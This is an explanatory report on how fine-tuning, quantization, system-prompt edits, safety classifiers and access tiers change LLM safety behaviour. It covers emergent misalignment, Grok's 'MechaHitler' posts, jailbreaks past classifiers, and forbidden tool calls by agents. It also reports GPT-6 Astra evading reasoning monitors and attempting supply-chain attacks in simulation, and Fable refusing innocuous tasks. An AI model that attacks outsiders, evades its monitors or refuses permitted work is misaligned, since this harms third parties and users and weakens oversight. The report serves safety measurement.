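Fine-tuning can also cause harm that a count of refusals doesn't detect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were also harmful or hostile. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers, while a tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

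The tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test like the one Qi and colleagues used. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. Training on bad financial advice can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B.

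The prompt changes the result here too. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked GPT-4o to answer in JSON, a structured data format, or as Python text, both of which look more like the training data. The Python format raised the rate in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A shop could test a fine-tuned assistant in ordinary prose, find no misaligned answers, and later ask it for JSON because the refund tool needs it. The new format might then bring out misaligned behaviour that the fine-tuning had created.

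It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Most of the datasets in these experiments are at least partly synthetic. One follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite used incorrect answers written by people and found broad misalignment, but mostly alongside incoherent output. A company that tunes a model on its own old, buggy code has reason to test for the problem but no good estimate of how likely it is.

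### Rounding the weights

Earlier studies disagreed about whether quantization makes models refuse more or less. Kaya compared the original and 4-bit versions of three small models, and registered the main tests in advance. One test began the model's reply to a harmful request with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, then checked whether the model continued it. The other used 400 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, and let the model begin its own reply.

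| Model | Change in harmful answers after a forced start | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points (not significant) | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points (not significant) | +3.8 points (not significant) |

Four of the six results are null. Of the other two, one shows a fall in compliance with jailbreaks and the other a rise. The 4-bit Llama model complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table's figure for Qwen2.5-3B comes from an automated judge. Kaya's own labelling gave a larger rise, 19.4 points, with a wide 95% interval from 6 to 33.

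An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control because it is almost identical to the original. In the forced-start test, its answers got a different label from the original's on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out, and the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. So a single prompt that the original refuses and a quantized copy answers is no evidence that quantization made the model less safe.

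Kaya also found that the shift depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. Shuffling the errors, or replacing them with random numbers of equal size, moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but these changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. Even when halved, the errors lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while barely affecting its ability to predict ordinary text.

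A test of general quality can also miss larger changes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Most of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Three formats with more than five bits per weight changed refusals by less than three points, according to the main judge's count.

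Refusals fell by 23 points in one of the nine, an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kaya's standard 4-bit copy of the same model became more cautious. The two studies used different conversion software and prompts. A record should therefore name the quantization method and the software, because "Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit" alone doesn't identify a configuration.

Averages over several models can hide differences in how quantization affects each one. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refused harmless questions. The pooled rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

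### Why small changes to the weights affect refusals

According to one explanation, safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. A refusal usually begins with words such as "I can't help with that", and the rest follows from them, so a slight change in the odds of those words could decide the whole answer. Kaya's results partly fit this explanation. The original Qwen2.5-3B almost never gave harmful answers when it opened the reply itself, but it gave them 18% of the time when Kaya forced the first eight tokens. The shift that 4-bit rounding caused in Llama disappeared when Kaya made the reply to each jailbreak begin with "Sure, here is", so the rounding seems to have affected how Llama opens its replies.

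For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues provide more direct but confounded evidence. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples without any harmful content, some of which paired ordinary requests with answers that began with a fixed, eager opening. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. But the examples also gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", so the increase can't be attributed to the opening alone. In Kadadekar's study, changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others.

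The other main explanation is drift in shared weights. The same weights produce recipes, refund decisions and refusals, so an adjustment for one task can affect the rest. The damage from high learning rates is consistent with this. *AsFT* tested the idea by penalising movement out of a "safety basin", a narrow region around the original weights. Harmful answers became rarer as the penalty grew, and accuracy on the new task held up. With Kaya's shuffled errors, movements of equal size had very different effects depending on their direction, so distance alone is a poor predictor.

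Drift does not seem to erase a model's knowledge of what is harmful. *DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, models' internal activity still differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, but their tendency to comply had increased. Lyu and colleagues' table supports this, because a safety prompt could not have cut failures from 11.00% to 1.08% if the tuned model had lost its ability to refuse. The two explanations are compatible, since a small drift would do the most damage where it changes the opening words.

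### What a certified update would guarantee

Most defences come with test results but no proof. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate a region T around the current weights in which every possible model meets a requirement:

for every θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ is a score for bad behaviour on an input x with correct output y, E is the average over a stated population of inputs, and δ is the highest average the developer accepts. After any training run, the developer moves the new weights to the nearest point in T. The guarantee then holds for any training data or method, even if somebody chose the data maliciously.

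Suppose φ is 1 when a model answers a harmful request and 0 when it refuses, and δ is 2%. The certificate would guarantee an average failure rate of at most 2% on that population of requests, with a small, stated probability of being wrong because the developer estimates the average from a sample. A model could meet this limit and still have a poor risk profile. For example, if requests for misinformation make up 2% of the population, the model could fail on all of them.

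It also would not guarantee that the model learns the new task. A region containing only the current weights is safe but allows no update, so the method searches for the largest region it can certify. The starting model must already meet the requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages, measuring accuracy. Refusals are harder to certify because someone must first define a harmful answer precisely enough to use in a calculation.

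The certificate would cover a 4-bit copy only if the rounded weights were still inside T. It would not cover a new system prompt, because the prompt is part of the input x. If a developer certified Lyu and colleagues' maths model on requests without the safety prompt and added the prompt later, the certificate would not rule out the rise from 6.83% to 18.08%.

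## Grok in 2025: a few lines of instructions and the posts they were applied to

A developer can also edit the system prompt without changing the weights. Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much such an edit can change. When a user tags @grok under a post on X, the social network Musk also owns, the bot replies in public. Its input therefore includes both xAI's instructions and whatever people have written in the thread.

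### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot, and the update added a set of retired instructions to Grok's input. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline, according to a company statement reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

During those hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links some of the posts to an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in left-wing extremism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

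xAI ran ablations to find out which instructions had caused this, and identified three lines. It blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported.

One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", with no limit on topic or target. Another told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI found that Grok sometimes set aside its core values to make a reply engaging. The third told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of the post and "Reflect that in your response". This led it to go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

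xAI published no failure rates and did not state which combinations of the three lines it had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether one line would have been enough.

The tone line instructed Grok to match the tone of strangers' posts, so its effect varied from thread to thread. It would produce a cheerful reply to a cheerful post about football, but it could also produce a hateful reply to a hateful post. As an invented example, suppose that one thread in 1,000 contains hate speech, and that the line raises Grok's failure rate in those threads from 1% to 50%. If Grok never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate rises from 0.001% to 0.05%. With the line in place, a tester who tried 1,000 random threads would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures, while one who tried 20 hateful threads would see about ten. Grok's replies were also posts in the same threads, so one hateful reply could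 become context for the next.

None of the three lines mentions hatred or violence, and two of them are about style. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found that leaked system prompts consist mostly of operational detail, not language about values or refusals. A reviewer who reads only the safety instructions would therefore skip most of the text. In spring 2026, a verbosity instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also affected more than style.

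### Other explanations for the July posts

xAI's account has no independent confirmation. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested Grok briefly during the incident and found it using terms common among antisemites, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). This confirms the behaviour but not its cause.

A newer line in the published prompt, on political incorrectness, is an obvious possible cause of the posts, but xAI did not name it as a cause after running its ablations. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were already complaining of this tilt by the morning of 8 July. xAI deleted the line on political incorrectness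 after the posts, though an expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* also doubted that it had caused them. On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, so the company apparently didn't think this wording was dangerous by itself.

Musk's explanations only partly agree with his company's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the instruction to match a thread's tone. Three days later, according to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". The prompt and the model may both have contributed, since an instruction to match tone can only produce praise of Hitler if the model's training has left it able to write such praise. Grok also sometimes brought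 up the Nazis unprompted, according to Engadget, so imitation of users can't explain every post.

The closest outside test measured political slant. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage of the Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, without these prompt edits, gave much more neutral answers. The test supports xAI's claim that a few lines could change Grok's answers considerably, but it didn't measure hate speech.

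### Who may edit the prompt

In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that an employee had bypassed the company's code review to make the change. xAI did not disclose the employee's name or the wording of the change. Grok gave users a version of the wording, but a model's description of its own prompt is unreliable.

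Users noticed this edit quickly because it affected conversations on almost any subject, whereas the July lines caused harm mostly in particular threads. Users were also the first to notice a similar edit in February, when an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said the employee had "thought it would help". One person with access to the prompt, whatever their intentions, could therefore change what Grok told everyone on X, and no test stopped the change before release. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that if a prompt edit was behind the May posts, xAI had deployed it without sufficient testing.

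After the May incident, xAI promised more monitoring and a rule that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Less than two months later, the retired lines reached the model through a code update. xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed that update. A review rule that covered only the prompt file could have missed the update, because the code that assembles the model's input can change while the file stays the same. Reviewers therefore need to see the complete text that reaches the model.

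### How "MechaHitler" came back through search

The July posts continued to affect Grok after xAI had removed the instructions. On 9 July the company released a new model, Grok 4, which could search the web and X before answering. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and repeated the name. xAI gave this explanation on 15 July in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

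The old prompt had led Grok to write the posts, people had spread them, and the search tool brought the copies into the input of a new model with a different prompt. Restoring the earlier instructions could not break this loop, because the harmful output was now part of the public material that Grok searched. Each time Grok repeated the name on X, it could add another result to later searches.

Similarly, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it often searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison saw it look up Musk's posts on Israel and Palestine, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that it consulted his views on whether to colonise Mars. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Its instruction for contentious topics was to find sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching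 for Musk's views* (2025). Grok drew on a wider range of sources when the question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you".

xAI responded by adding more text to the prompt. One new line told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on its own identity and that it should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction, which suggests that a user's request could still trigger the search. Blocking the search in the harness would be more dependable, but the harness would first have to recognise questions about Grok's identity. xAI had already written in the prompt that it was working on a fix to the model.

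### One added paragraph, six models

xAI changed several things within a few weeks, so the Grok incidents don't show how much the wording alone mattered. Controlled experiments can measure that by varying only the wording, with the same model and requests.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for work in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, then asked for data that the models should not have accessed. Some requests used jailbreaks and others were plain. In the base prompt, they told the model to use its tools to help the user. They used this prompt alone or added one of two short paragraphs. In the safety paragraph, they told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and in the tool paragraph, they told it to call all relevant tools before responding. The table gives the share of runs in which the model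 attempted a forbidden tool call, with about 750 runs in each cell.

| Model | Base prompt | With safety paragraph | With tool paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The safety paragraph helped every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points. The tool paragraph raised the failure rate of five models, though the increases for Claude and Kimi were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It lowered DeepSeek's failure rate by 29 points. Its effects on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were in opposite directions and differed by 44 points, so a developer who tested the paragraph on one of them would have predicted the wrong direction for the other. Llama-2's safety prompt also had opposite effects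 on two fine-tuned copies of one model.

DeepSeek's improvement came mostly from using its tools less. With the tool paragraph, it called no tools in 35% of runs, up from 7%, and the researchers could not explain why. When it did call a tool, its failure rate fell only from 86% to 78%. Claude's failure rate with the base prompt was low for a similar reason, as it called no tools in 74% of runs. An assistant that avoids its tools is safer in this test but may be useless for its job, so a developer should also measure whether it completes legitimate tasks.

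A chat-only test could have missed much of the harm. With the tool paragraph in place, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call in the same run. The paragraph also raised the rate of forbidden calls on legitimate requests from 1.8% to 7.7% across all six models.

### Cautious wording in two places

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email assistants that decide alone whether to open links. Each model judged the same 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or money), under ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails with a prompt that put security first, and 97% with one that stressed efficiency. The efficiency prompt described an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays, which a real company might well ask for.

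With the security prompt, the models on average let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With the efficiency prompt, they let through 55% and blocked 26%.

Litvak also separately varied the system prompt and the instruction that accompanied each email, making each either neutral or focused on security. The results for Gemini 3 Flash show the effect of focusing both on security.

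| Share of phishing emails caught | Neutral instruction with the email | Security instruction with the email |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The security system prompt and the cautious instruction each improved phishing detection alone, but using both caught fewer phishing emails than using the security system prompt with a neutral instruction. The detection rate was 52.8% with neither, 67.4% with only the cautious instruction, 98.5% with only the security system prompt, and 85.7% with both. The interaction contrast is 85.7 − 98.5 − 67.4 + 52.8, or −27.4 points. Part of this was unavoidable, because adding both gains to the 52.8% baseline would give 113.1%, but the limit of 100% can't explain the drop from 98.5% to 85.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, falling from 97.8% to 93.1%.

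More specific instructions helped some models and made others miss more phishing. Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @) matched the domain of the links. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose to 93.7%, from an average of 32.8% under six ordinary prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 94.6% to as low as 75.4%, and Litvak suggests that it stopped using other clues. But under the ordinary prompts, Haiku had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails. With the best version of the new instructions for Haiku, it blocked only 7.1% of them and still caught 90.9% of the phishing. The change looks harmful only if false alarms are ignored, and few companies would prefer an assistant that blocks most of their legitimate email.

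The gain also depended on which emails were tested. In the main test, the sender and link domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate messages. That is unusually high, because colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls on other sites. To check whether this mattered, Litvak wrote 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them, compared with 3.8% of legitimate emails in the main test, and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, compared with 1.1%. As with Grok's tone line, results on one kind of material were a poor guide to results on another.

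### Better judgement or more caution

A prompt can reduce harmful answers by helping a model recognise harmful requests or by making it refuse more often in general. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with a method from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

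d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both.

The experiment covered 13 models and eight types of system prompt, each written at three levels of clarity. The choice of model largely determined d′, while the prompt mostly changed c. On average, c was 0.553 with prompts that asked for direct answers and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, this drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

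Clearer wording had much the same effect. Some prompts only named a priority, while others gave explicit conditions and a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. The more explicit prompts lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, but d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A developer who clarifies a safety instruction should therefore expect more refusals, including wrong ones, but not better judgement.

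The finding is better established for open models than for the most advanced ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. They used a small language model to classify the answers, and a human rater agreed with 69% of the labels in a sample of 105. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording such a judge's instructions could change the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points. Cartagena and Teixeira avoided this problem in their main measure by using fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls. Developers who use a model as a judge should keep its prompt the same when comparing an application before and after an edit.

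## One model under different safeguards: Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT-6 Astra

A company can also leave the model and its instructions alone and change only the rules and filters around them. Anthropic sells one model this way under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but its safeguards block some work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed for vetted users. Anthropic released the first pair on 9 June 2026 and a newer pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests from the public but accepts them from selected users.

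### Who gets which version

The launch post, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes one access programme for life scientists and another for people who defend computer systems. At launch, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Life scientists who join get looser biology safeguards, but all other safeguards stay in place, so the name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one configuration. Business customers can also use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review.

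Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results, because weaker models took over the tasks that the safeguards flagged.

### What the classifiers check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer pair describes a two-stage check on cyber requests. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then reviews only those conversations, so it does not review requests the probe misses. The two results together determine whether to block.

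The classifiers distinguish four categories of cyber request, which Anthropic published after the first pair's launch. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use is work that both attackers and professional security testers do, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block both categories. As a precaution, they also blocked much low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Benign work, such as debugging or fixing known flaws, should pass. Whether an exploit is legitimate or criminal depends on who is writing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't reliably tell that from the text. The access programmes provide that information by vetting people in advance.

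On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers flagged cyber requests instead of Fable. The policy layer therefore also determines which model the user gets. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), flagged biology requests also went to Opus 4.8 in June, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic at first planned to alter some queries and steer the model's internal activity, without telling users, so that the model wouldn't help people develop competing frontier models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, a developer who got a weak answer in a test might have blamed the prompt or the tools, with no way to find the real cause.

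### Where to set the threshold

A typical classifier scores each request, and the application blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more disallowed requests but also more legitimate ones. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are disallowed, and its developer compares two thresholds.

| Invented figures | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
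|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 90% |
| Disallowed requests that pass | 50 | 100 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Mistaken blocks | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The loose threshold doubles the number of disallowed requests that pass, but it blocks 4,995 fewer legitimate users, assuming each sends one request. Most blocks under either threshold are still mistakes, because legitimate requests outnumber disallowed ones by 999 to 1.

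Loosening the threshold spares about 100 legitimate users a mistaken block for each extra disallowed request it lets through. It is worthwhile only if one such request does less than 100 times the harm of a mistaken block. That may be true of a request for a crude joke, but not of a request for help with a biological weapon. The balance also depends on who uses the application. If 10,000 of the million requests were disallowed, the same change would let 500 more pass and spare 4,950 legitimate users, or about 10 for each extra disallowed request.

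A more capable model can make each missed request more harmful, so a threshold that suited the old model may be too loose for its successor. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and cites Fable 5.1's stronger cyber abilities as the reason for keeping a wide margin. Users noticed the extra refusals immediately. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said that Fable refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

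Within weeks, Anthropic again accepted more false alarms in order to block more misuse. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The post doesn't quantify the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether blocking the technique was worth them. The benefit may have been small, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

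### A rewritten rule with no change to the model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August 2026 it announced an update that changed only the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. They then used these rules to make new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Someone who asked for help with a lab result became much more likely to get an answer from Fable 5, although the model itself had not changed. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

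The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate from before or after the update. The update could have made the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, less cautious overall, or both. Anthropic's description suggests both, because it mentions finer distinctions and a boundary that now lets more requests through.

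Fable 5.1 came with another rule change that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, though they still can't search compiled programs or develop exploits. Anthropic expects the cyber safeguards in Claude Code to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that drop comes from permitting searches that the old rules restricted. A developer who compares error rates across such a change should score the same requests under both sets of rules. Otherwise the rates can improve just because the definition of an error has changed.

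### Which configuration a finding describes

The cyber results in Anthropic's system card come from Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to exploit flaws in Firefox's script engine, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. It produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic reports no such figures for Fable 5.1. It reasons that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired consistently across these tests.

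This reasoning covers only requests that the classifiers catch. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to bypass them and never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions it got one by combining Fable's answers to permitted requests with work from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well on their own. A classifier that checks one product's conversations can't detect what a user does with the answers elsewhere.

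The card's tests of ordinary harmful requests, which Anthropic ran without its production classifiers, use the two names differently. Where these tests distinguish the names, "Mythos 5.1" means the model accessed through the developer interface (API) with no system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai with a nearly final version of its system prompt. The difference between them therefore comes from the prompt. The failure rates below are the shares of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response.

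| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The newer model fails more often than Opus 5 without the website's system prompt (5.33% against 3.66%) and less often with it (0.47% against 1.46%). The drop with the prompt is 2.66 percentage points larger for the newer model, though the two models may not have had the same website prompt. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of the failures discouraged the harmful act but included too much detail. The website prompt also raised mistaken refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. A shop that builds its assistant on the API writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume the 0.47% rate applies to its customers.

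### GPT-6 Astra's access tiers

Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but doesn't create exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that advanced cyber work would be available first to a small group of testers and later to members of an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk than from the general public. OpenAI trained this adjustable limit into the model, so part of Astra's policy layer is in its weights.

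OpenAI also uses classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and to stop actions that appear unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. If the kitchen-appliance shop's assistant ran on Astra, a false alarm could stop it after it had paid a refund but before it told the customer.

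How well this monitoring works depends on the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors. An unchanged monitor that worked well on Sol could therefore catch less on Astra.

### What a test without classifiers can tell the public

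In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, whereas in an earlier AISI test agents acted on the live internet.

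Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, with no safeguards to stop them. In another, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour, as Socket also reports.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on planted targets (OpenAI) | 56% of tests | none |
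| Serious flags on coding tasks (OpenAI) | 1.35 per 1,000 | 0.63 per 1,000 |
| Unauthorised supply-chain attack activity (AISI) | less often | more often |

The tests measured different behaviour, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI based the planted-target test on a real incident and had strengthened its training afterwards, so Astra may have improved most in that kind of situation. Socket notes that even in the coding tasks, Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

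AISI's result shows that Astra can attack outsiders on its own initiative in a simulation, so its safety in such situations depends partly on the safeguards around it. The result doesn't give the public product's failure rate. One could estimate that rate for similar tasks by multiplying the attack rate without safeguards by the share of attacks that the production safeguards fail to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra attacked in 20% of runs without safeguards and Sol in 4%. If the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks by either model, the rates would be 1% for Astra and 0.2% for Sol. If they stopped 99% of Astra's attacks and 95% of Sol's, both rates would be 0.2%. AISI's test can't show what share of attacks the safeguards really stop. That share may depend more on the monitoring for unauthorised actions than on the cyber classifiers, which are mainly there to prevent misuse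 by people. The test also doesn't show how often ordinary customers give Astra a task in which such an attack is possible.

The finding applies more directly to people with special access, whose cyber safeguards are looser. OpenAI says its monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, so even these people don't use the configuration that AISI tested.

### Harmless documents can change a guardrail's verdict

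A guardrail's accuracy also depends on the text that other layers add to its input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails, three from Meta's Llama Guard family and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once with only the request and once with five Wikipedia passages retrieved for it. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

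The guardrails changed their verdict on an average of 10.9% of the requests, ranging from 3% to 24%. In 72% of these flips, a correct verdict became wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, flipping on 24% of the requests, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse.

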